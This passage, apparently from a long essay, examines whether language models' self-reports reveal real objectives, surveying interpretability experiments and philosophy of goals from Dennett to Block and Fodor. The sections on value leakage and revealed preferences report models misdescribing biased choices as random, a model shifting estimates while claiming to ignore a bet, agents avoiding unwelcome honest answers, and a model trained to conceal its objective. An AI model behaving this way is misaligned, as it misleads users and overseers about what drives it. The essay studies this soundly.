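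### How much introspection a useful report needs

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states that the input alone does not reveal, and it must come from a representation of those states, which they call second-order computation. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow unusually large. The rule could be reliable without representing anything as the model's own state.

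A self-report can be evidence of an operative objective without meeting the second condition. If one representation of Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings causes the model both to reject the condo and to report a weight of −80, the report shows what drives the choice, even if the model doesn't represent the dislike as its own.

Singh and colleagues also showed that a report can easily seem to track an internal state. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had steered Claude models towards a concept and found that they sometimes reported an "injected thought". Steering avoids the problem of the stored fact because it involves no training. Singh and colleagues repeated the test on open models and added trials without steering, in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B very rarely reported an injection in normal trials, but often did in the added ones. Even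 when they could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, they could not reliably distinguish this from steering. Their reports may therefore reflect only that something is unusual.

### Accurate choices before accurate reports

Atkinson and colleagues looked inside models trained using Plunkett and colleagues' method. They trained *adapters*, small sets of extra weights attached to each layer, on open models from the Qwen3 family while keeping the original weights fixed. The training data consisted only of choices for 100 characters. For each character, the team compared the preferences it had set, those it inferred from the model's choices, and those the model reported.

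In the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, accurate reports emerged long after accurate choices. At checkpoint 1,000, the preferences inferred from the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with those the team had set, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. At checkpoint 3,000, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had never received an example of a report. If every training choice had also taught a matching description, choices and reports should have improved more closely together. The delay is some evidence against the simplest kind of causal bypassing, though a stored description might just take longer to form.

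When the team let the model reason before answering, the delay was smaller and the model's reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training. The paper doesn't explain why, but a model that reasons could imagine some choices and infer its preferences from them. The team tested only one training run this way.

Smaller models learned to choose about as well, with correlations of around 0.9, but did not learn to report their preferences accurately. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reports correlated negatively with the choices. Such a model might reliably pick quiet washing machines but tend to report that it favours noise. If the reports were unrelated to the learned preferences, their correlation with the choices should be near zero, so a negative correlation suggests that some information about the preferences reaches the report but comes out reversed. Atkinson and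 colleagues cannot explain this reversal. A model can choose consistently and competently without describing its choices even roughly correctly.

### Storing preferences where reports can use them

A language model's layers work in sequence, so if the middle layers put preferences into words, they cannot use a preference that only appears in later layers. Atkinson and colleagues tested this idea by removing the adapter from more and more of the 32-billion-parameter model's 64 layers, starting from either end, and measuring how well choices and reports still matched the preferences the researchers had set. Removal took effect five to six layers earlier in the later checkpoint, whose reports were accurate, than in the other checkpoint. The information about preferences had evidently moved towards the start of the network between the two checkpoints.

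This comparison alone doesn't show that the move improved the reports, since much else could have changed over 2,000 steps of training. The team therefore controlled the location directly. When they trained adapters on all 40 layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, its reports were inaccurate. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the reports were markedly more accurate and the choices remained good. Training only later layers didn't help. Faithfulness was about zero when the first 20 or more layers stayed fixed, and negative when the first 5, 10 or 15 did. The improvement therefore can't be explained by the smaller number of trainable weights. This is good evidence that location matters, at least in this model.

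The results on Google's Gemma 4 were partly similar. Of 15 training configurations, only some with the 31-billion-parameter model produced both accurate choices and accurate reports. The accurately reporting model that the team examined also represented its preferences in early layers. But reports either improved along with choices or stayed poor, rather than improving after a delay.

### Comparing the components used for deciding and reporting

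If a report is grounded, the parts of the network that matter for deciding should also matter for reporting. To measure this, Atkinson and colleagues used *attribution patching*, a quicker approximation to interchange interventions. Instead of switching each component on or off and rerunning the network, it estimates the effect from slopes:

effect of a component ≈ what the component adds to the activations × slope of the error

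The error is the difference between the model's output and its output with the adapter fully on. If a component adds 0.5 to an activation, and the error falls by 2 for each unit added there, its estimated effect on the error is −1. The slope changes as the adapter is turned on, so the team averaged it over seven stages between off and on.

This gives one list of effects for deciding and another for reporting. The team compared them by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. For example, (3, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0) have a similarity of 0.99, while (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) have one of 0.1.

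For the comparison, the team trained pairs of small adapters on the choices of a single new character, with one adapter in each pair added to the early checkpoint and the other to the late one. They kept 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well but only the one on the late checkpoint reported accurately. The average similarity was 0.34 for these faithful late-checkpoint models and 0.08 for the unfaithful early-checkpoint ones. Layer 38 was the most important for reporting in both groups. It was also the most important for deciding in the faithful models, but in the unfaithful ones that was layer 49. This is consistent with the idea that the unfaithful models computed their preferences in layers too deep for the report to use.

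An auditor could calculate this similarity without understanding the reports, but it doesn't yet work as a test of an individual model, because the similarities varied widely among the faithful models (standard deviation 0.26) and overlapped with those of the unfaithful ones. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low similarity may be a "correct confabulator", whose accurate reports are not grounded.

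The faithful models all shared one checkpoint and the unfaithful ones another, so any other difference between the two checkpoints could also have produced the gap. An appendix avoids this problem by comparing 100 characters within the early checkpoint, whose reports were more accurate for some characters than for others. Similarity and faithfulness correlated at only 0.20, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero.

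Because attribution scores are estimates, the team checked them with *cross-task patching*. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the full adapter's effect on the other task these reproduced. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than unfaithful ones to reproduce the same share of the effect. Even randomly chosen matrices reproduced more of the effect in faithful adapters.

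These interventions show that deciding and reporting share weights in the faithful models. This makes it less likely that the models report from a description stored separately from the preferences they act on, but doesn't rule it out, because one matrix can carry several kinds of information. The decisive experiment would change the preference itself. A team could train two characters to choose between the same washing machines, then copy the internal representation of one character's preferences into a run about the other. If the reports are grounded in those preferences, the choices and reports should change together.

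### Stated values and everyday choices

The trained preferences were artificial, but other studies compare what models say they value with what they choose without first training a preference into them. Economists call these *stated* and *revealed* preferences, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten values, such as security and tradition, then asked them to choose actions in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit posts. The average correlation between questionnaire answers and choices was 0.32 for the models, compared with 0.41 for 47 people. Different models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00, although their questionnaire answers differed more. Another model's choices therefore predicted a model's choices much better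 than its own questionnaire answers did.

The size of this gap depends heavily on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 models' rankings of 16 values with their decisions in moral dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side in every question. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the questions about values, since this removed its weakest preferences from the ranking. When models could also answer this way in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models because so few decisive answers remained. A low correlation may therefore mean that a model has no settled ranking to report, rather than that it reports one wrongly.

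Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, examined language models' explanations of particular choices. The models chose between, for example, two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety and two other attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most. A logistic regression fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones. The attribute it identified as most important matched the one the language model named in 61.0% of cases. The two differed in 42% of cases when the two strongest attributes contributed about equally, and in 11% when one clearly dominated.

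To find out which account was better, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the two disagreed and removed one attribute from the description of both options. Removing the attribute identified by the regression changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named, so the regression identified the influential attribute more often than the model did.

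### One accurate report and one false one

A model can describe its preferences accurately and still misdescribe how it chose. The team behind *Value Leakage* had models rate 100 leisure activities, then asked them in separate contexts to pick one of two at random for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. With access to a clock that could serve as a source of random digits, the correlation was still 0.53, because the model often decided how to interpret the digits after seeing them. With a simulated coin it fell to 0.14. The model mostly presented its picks as random. Its ratings were a faithful self-report, at least as a guide to these picks, but its account of the picking was not. (The ratings might express what the model thinks best for the friends, which the researchers could not fully rule out.)

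The same study asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause, and one on the other side would send it to a bad cause. In one case, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 revised its estimate from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was ignoring the bet. Across all the questions, about nine in ten of its answers fell on the side that helped the good cause, where an unbiased model would average half. "Get the money to the good cause" is therefore a good descriptive objective here, even though the model said the bet did not influence it.

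The gap between what models say and what they do widens when tasks involve real actions. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gave models the same value conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, and found very different priorities in the two formats. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), agents using websites often named a value such as sustainability in their reasoning and identified the options that matched it, but did not consistently choose them. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and these preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. An auditor relying on a questionnaire could easily miss these tendencies.

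### When a self-description is evidence of an operative objective

We can treat a model's account of its goal like any other hypothesis about its behaviour. If the account predicts what the model does in new situations, it is a good descriptive objective, wherever the model got it from. It becomes evidence of an operative objective when the model could not have guessed it or inferred it from its own outputs, and when changing the internal state that guides the model's choices changes the account to match. The experiments with random preferences meet the first requirement. The evidence on shared components partly meets the second, but only for groups of models.

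Several features of these experiments made reporting easier than it would be for a broad goal. The prompt listed the five attributes, so the model only had to supply numbers. The preferences combined in a simple sum. They also belonged to named characters, so the model may have learned them much as it learns other facts about a character. Training gave the model no reason to hide them, whereas the model in the hidden-objective audit had learned to conceal its objective.

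The most important control is keeping descriptions of the objective out of the training text, which is also the hardest control to maintain for a broad goal. Plunkett and colleagues could ensure that no training text mentioned the weight Macbeth gave to ceiling height. A commercial assistant, however, is trained on many descriptions of what assistants are supposed to want, including some that its developers add. If it says that it aims to be helpful and honest, the statement may be true and even grounded, but the model would probably say the same if some other objective guided its actions.

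## Whether there is any fact beyond useful description

An assistant's stated aims might fit its behaviour without being its real aims, but only if having an aim takes more than behaving accordingly. Daniel Dennett denied that it does. If he was right, the experiments in the previous sections can still show how a network works, but they cannot distinguish networks that really have goals from networks that only seem to.

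### Dennett's true believers

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know of the thing's composition. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will do what its designer built it to do. Most people predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

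According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense. He denied that this includes everything. We could say that a lectern stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but he replied that we already knew it would stay put and invented the beliefs to match, so we gained no prediction. In *Get Real* (Dennett, 1994), a reply to critics, he added that no single success counts for much. He was impressed that we can make any number of predictions about people on demand, just by assuming that they are rational, and that most of these predictions beat chance by a wide margin.

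Another worry is that being a believer would then depend on the observer's ignorance. Dennett imagined Martians who can calculate the path of every particle in a stockbroker's body, and so can predict the exact finger movements that order 500 shares of General Motors without attributing beliefs or desires to him. But if they don't also see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed a pattern that exists whether or not anyone looks for it. How well the intentional stance works therefore doesn't depend on the observer, even though adopting it is a choice.

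There may be no practical alternative to describing language models in terms of beliefs and goals. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* points out that thinking of a model as network layers running on graphics cards hardly helps anyone prompt it. This is true for users, but researchers who edit activations base some of their predictions on the network's internals.

When people contradict or deceive themselves, the intentional stance may support two interpretations equally well, and Dennett held that there is then no fact about exactly what they believe or want. The maze mouse that reaches the cheese 71% of the time could be a similar case. If "it wants cheese but is drawn to corners" and "it wants whichever is easier to reach" predicted its moves equally well in every possible maze, Dennett would say there is no fact about which description is correct.

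Dennett considered a system's internal organisation relevant. A thermostat could control the water level in a tank instead of the temperature of a room, so its states are hardly about heat. If it also had eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to shop around for fuel, its internal organisation would have to be so specific that it would suit almost no other job. Dennett also thought it likely, though not certain, that a pattern in the brain roughly matches the pattern of beliefs and desires found in behaviour, because nobody had imagined another way for a finite brain to cope with so many situations. An operative objective would be a small part of such an inner pattern. Dennett could accept that some networks have one, but he would not make it a condition for having a goal.

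### Keeping goals or dropping them

Adam Shimi proposed a version of this view for AI. In Shimi's original formulation, two systems that behave identically in every possible environment are equally goal-directed, even if one contains a giant lookup table and the other a little person who makes the decisions. Shimi argued that researchers ask about goal-directedness to find out whether systems will be safe and competitive, and that those properties depend only on what the systems do.

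Caring about something for its effects is a weak reason to define it by those effects. Doctors care about infections because of what they do to patients, but they define an infection by the microbe rather than the symptoms, because the microbe causes the symptoms and identifying it helps predict later ones. For the same reason, it might be worth defining a network's goal by the internal cause of its behavior.

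Shimi later called many of these early ideas confused, and clarified the position in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*. Shimi still ascribes beliefs and desires to systems, unlike behaviourists who do without them. Shimi also accepts that researchers will probably have to examine a system's structure to check whether it is goal-directed, because they can't watch it in every environment. Shimi and a researcher looking for an operative objective could therefore run the same experiments on the same network, and disagree only about whether the structure they found was the goal or evidence of it.

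*Goal reductionists* take the more radical view that a trained network has learned many responses, each triggered by certain circumstances, and has no underlying goal. An observer, or a self-aware network, may sum up some of these responses by naming a goal, but the attribution follows from the behaviour. Dennett would say that a mouse which predictably heads for cheese wants cheese, whether or not it has an inner cheese-goal. A goal reductionist would say that it has no inner cheese-goal, so "it wants cheese" is only shorthand for how it responds to mazes. Both give up the distinction between real and apparent goals, since Dennett doesn't require a goal to be internal and the reductionist denies that there are any goals.

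Reductionists support their view with a puzzle that Jerry Fodor raised about evolution. Frogs snap at flies, but frogs that aimed at small dark dots would have eaten as well as frogs that aimed at flies, so natural selection could not have favoured either aim. Fodor took this to be a problem for the theory of natural selection. Reductionists answer that frogs never had such a precise aim, only a habit of snapping that fed them in the conditions they met. This answer is fair as long as the dots that frogs meet are flies. But "get the coin" and "go right" were equivalent for the CoinRun agent in the same way until someone moved the coin, and then it mattered a great deal which description was better.

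Reductionists also argue that even an explicit objective inside a system may poorly describe what the whole system pursues. Suppose a hospital has a language model draft several plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the model drafted vastly more plans, reductionists would expect the classifier to pick freak plans that happen to score well, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than ever more cunning ways of avoiding lawsuits.

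This is a good reason to distrust the label on a component, but the component still affects the plans. If engineers replaced the classifier with one that predicts costs, the hospital would get different plans. The system has an operative objective, which is to get a low score from this classifier rather than to avoid lawsuits.

### Two tasks and a thousand sets of weights

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Following Dennett, they allow that several attributions of goals may be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. On this view, a measurement shows how well a system fits the framework the researcher applied, not a property of the system alone.

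Rajcic and Søgaard also ran an experiment to challenge the idea that goals have a detectable form inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating points drawn from two bell-shaped clusters, but the clusters' centres and spreads differed between tasks. They then used probes to predict which task a network had learned from its raw weights. Once there were enough networks for a meaningful result, linear and non-linear probes both did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the type of probe may be to blame, but they suspect a deeper reason. So many arrangements of weights serve the same goal, they suggest, that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

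A probe of weights can fail without any such conclusion following, as a small example shows. Each network in the example multiplies its input by a weight w and then by a weight v. One task is to double the input, and the other is to double it and reverse its sign.

| Task | w | v | Output for an input of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Double | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Double and reverse | 1 | −2 | −2 |
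| Double and reverse | −1 | 2 | −2 |

No linear probe of w and v can separate the two tasks, because no weighted sum of w and v is higher for both doubling networks than for both reversing ones. The product of the weights does separate them, and so does running each network once. In larger networks, reordering the hidden units also leaves the output unchanged, so weights at the same position in the list may play different roles in different networks. A flexible probe could in principle learn to allow for this, but a thousand examples may be too few.

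The experiment therefore has little bearing on methods that read activations within a single network. The channels that tracked the cheese in Mini and colleagues' network did so across mazes, and the researchers could check this by editing them. Even Xu and Rivera's classifier, which Rajcic and Søgaard criticise, read activations rather than weights, and its networks were copies of one Llama model that probably still shared much of their internal layout. The result is evidence against the possibility of a universal detector that could be trained on one collection of networks and applied to the raw weights of unrelated ones.

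It is also an odd test of whether there is a fact to find, because the probes missed a difference between the two groups of networks that anyone could have found by giving each a few points to classify. The task of sorting points into two clusters is hardly a goal in the sense that worries people about AI agents.

Rajcic and Søgaard make a better argument with the example of a mouse that has learned to find cheese but registers only something yellow. Whether the mouse is looking for cheese depends partly on what is yellow in its surroundings, so a complete inspection of its brain could not settle the question. The argument is right, and it limits what any internal method can show. Inspection may reveal which feature guides the mouse, but finding out what that feature corresponds to in the world requires examining the mouse's surroundings or testing it with a yellow gem in the maze.

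### A machine with every answer stored

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block argued that two systems could behave identically in all possible circumstances even though only one was intelligent. He imagined programmers who list every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which at least one party replies sensibly. They might keep the replies consistent by answering as Block's Aunt Bertha would. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse for an hour as well as Aunt Bertha, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster".

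The argument also applies to goals. A lookup table with an entry for every possible maze would always bring the mouse to the cheese, and every prediction based on "it wants cheese" would come true. If the table still wants nothing, then wanting depends on more than behaviour.

Block argued that certain inner processes rule out intelligence, but he did not claim that intelligence requires one particular kind of process. In his view, Martians who behaved like us but processed information quite differently would still be intelligent. Applied to mazes, his argument disqualifies the table but gives no reason to prefer the planner to a network of many small tendencies, so it does not show that a goal must take the form of an operative objective.

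A machine that memorised every meaningful conversation could never fit into our universe. Block considered an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, which makes about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred sentences, far more than there are particles. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends the conclusion that no memorising machine could pass such a test. Block thought the physical limit was beside the point, because his opponents were defining intelligence and one logically possible counterexample refutes a definition.

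Dennett saw no point in definitions of that kind. Physicists once identified magnets by the fact that they attract iron, and later found that the atoms in magnets line up in a certain way. If something attracted iron without that alignment, Dennett thought physicists would worry much more about the failure of their theory than about what to call the object. He took the same attitude to minds. Dennett held that a brain full of sawdust could not sustain beliefs, since beliefs need some structure that can change as they do. If a plausible believer turned out to lack such structure, he would have more important things to worry about than what to call it.

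Dennett also denied that looking up answers is a sign of mindlessness. Somebody has to work the answers out, and he didn't think it mattered much when. Navigators show foresight when they go to sea with the hard trigonometry already worked out in a book of tables. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake composing witty replies to remarks nobody had yet made, they would still have been Wilde's witticisms.

This is convincing for Wilde, who would have done the work himself. The programmers did the work for Block's machine, which Block compared to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Dennett conceded that a look inside might leave us unsure who the intelligent agent was. So Block and Dennett agree that someone must have done the thinking, but differ over whether to credit the machine. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's argument on other grounds,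 holding that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence.

A trained network is very unlikely to be a complete lookup table, since even the maze network had far too few weights to store one. Partial memorisation is much harder to rule out for a language model, which could combine a small set of stored replies with a collection of tricks. Block suggested that such a mixture might do as well as most people.

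### Desires as inner causes

Other philosophers defined a desire partly as an inner cause of action. For Fodor, to want cheese is to have an inner symbol that stands for getting cheese and functions as a desire in the mind's computations, combining with beliefs to produce action. Fred Dretske tried to explain how an inner state's meaning could affect what the state does. Suppose a state of a rat's brain indicates that a lever is present, and pressing the lever rewards the rat with food when it is hungry. Learning then connects that brain state to pressing because of what the state indicates. The desire for food is the state that makes food rewarding, and it helps cause the pressing.

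The frozen maze network is a doubtful case on Dretske's account. It has activations that indicate where the cheese is, and training connected them to moves because acting on them earned reward. But the training program made cheese rewarding, and that program is no longer there. The recurrent network that received its rewards as an input and adjusted its choices to them fits the account better.

These theories are appealing because we treat desires as causes, as when we say that the mouse turned left because it wanted the cheese. If wanting the cheese only means being predictable in a certain way, it is hard to see how that could have made the mouse turn. Dennett's example of the broker suggests an answer. If we know that he wanted the shares, we can infer that the order would have gone through even if his fingers had moved differently, which we could not infer from a full account of how his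 fingers moved. This is a real explanation, but of a different sort, because it identifies what would have happened anyway without identifying which part of the broker one would have to alter to stop him.

Fodor and Dennett also disagreed about where to begin. Dennett argued that we start from behaviour that ordinary psychology predicts well and then look for internal mechanisms that account for it. If we had found "belief-boxes" in people's heads, and nearly identical ones sitting inert inside redwood trees, we would have wanted a theory of the boxes first, but nobody has found anything like that. He likewise held that an inner feature is a representation because of its role in regulating behaviour. The two sides are closer on this point than they appear, because neither would count information as a representation if a probe can decode it but the network never uses it.

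Philosophers disagree about how far Dennett was a realist. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore start from his own sketch of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, only indispensable ways of talking. That view sounds like goal reductionism. But Dennett had called his position a mild sort of realism in "True Believers", and by 1994 he no longer called it instrumentalism, though he still described talk of beliefs and desires as "a hugely idealized oversimplification of the messy realities of psychology".

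### Whether the pattern will continue

Rohin Shah raised a more practical difficulty in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), an exposition of Dennett for AI safety researchers. People who argue that AI is dangerous usually predict that a system will do something it has never done before, and explain this by saying that it has the wrong goal. If having a goal just means that the intentional stance predicts the system's behaviour, this explanation doesn't support the prediction. The stance has worked in the situations observed so far, but none of them involved a catastrophe, so its success doesn't show that it would work in one that did.

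jbkjr replied that we can require a description to predict new situations as well as old ones. To build a description that does so, however, we would want it to mirror the causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, which calls for assumptions about the system's architecture and training. Shah agreed with this.

They were right to agree. Dennett's definition covers future behaviour too, since a system that stops being predictable from the intentional stance was never reliably predictable. But the definition doesn't tell us which systems will stop being predictable. Dennett thought the stance would probably work for people because evolution had shaped them to believe and want roughly what they ought to. Training gives us a similar reason to trust the stance for a network, but only in situations like those of training. In other situations, we need another reason to expect the network to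 remain predictable in this way. When Dennett discussed predicting an alarm clock full of liquid helium, he advised going back to physics.

### Positions in between

Carlsmith describes a spectrum from clean to messy goal-directedness, so someone who believes in inner goals need not give a yes-or-no answer about whether a system has them. Carlsmith would also expect the messier of two systems to be less robust even if both are equally predictable today, a prediction that does not follow from a purely behavioural definition.

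David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in AI*, proposes that researchers explain the mechanisms and behaviour of AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a door is locked or wanting it open. The ambitious version would be a running log of everything a system believes and wants. Finding that a model represents a door would not be enough, because the log has to record whether the model believes that the door is open, wants it open or is merely considering it. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* explains that researchers often pursue this aim by searching for inner representations that could be the attitudes. It objects, as its title indicates, that interpretability also needs behaviour. An activation that stands for "the door is open" looks the same whether it is a belief or a wish, and the difference lies in what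 the system goes on to do.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, accordingly require both inner representations and dispositions to act. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe a less demanding option, *interpretationism*, on which a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that very simple creatures could have beliefs and desires in this sense, and that having them implies nothing about consciousness. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly treats the conditions for having beliefs and desires as fairly undemanding, and urges more caution about consciousness.

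If a language model does have desires, they may not belong to the model as a whole. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman suggest that each conversation is a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. This would help explain Mazeika and colleagues' finding that one set of weights yields quite different rankings when the model plays Bernie Sanders and when it plays Donald Trump. It would also mean that a standing goal, in the sense of a preference that appears in every conversation, is shared by many agents rather than held by one.

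### Disputes about networks and disputes about the word

Suppose a planner, a complete table and a network of many small tendencies all make the same moves in every possible maze, and always reach the cheese. These are the verdicts of the main views:

| View | Planner | Complete table | Many small tendencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Wants cheese | Wants cheese | Wants cheese |
| Goal reductionism | No underlying goal | No underlying goal | No underlying goal |
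| Block's argument, applied to goals | May want cheese | Does not | May want cheese |
| Desires as inner causes | Perhaps, as it represents where the cheese is | Does not | Does not |

No experiment could correct an entry in this table, because people who hold these views can agree about every weight, activation and move and still disagree about which of those facts to call a "goal". Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants cheese or only this cheese. Once we know what the mouse would do with every kind of cheese, that question is also only about which words to use.

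Goal reductionism also makes a claim that experiments can test, that networks learn only responses tied to particular circumstances. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed counts against the strong form of this claim, because the same few filters extend routes all over the board. A reductionist can fairly answer that nobody has found an objective in that network that could be edited to redirect the network toward a different goal. Whether the network contains such an objective is a factual question, and a successful edit would settle it.

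The suggestion that each conversation is a separate agent can also be partly tested. Researchers could give a model the same choices in thousands of unrelated conversations, under different characters and instructions, and see which preferences persist. If some did, they could look for a shared cause in the activations and check whether suppressing it removed the preference in every conversation. Dennett, Fodor and the reductionists would each describe a positive result differently, but under any of their descriptions the shared cause would be the place to start changing the model's behaviour.
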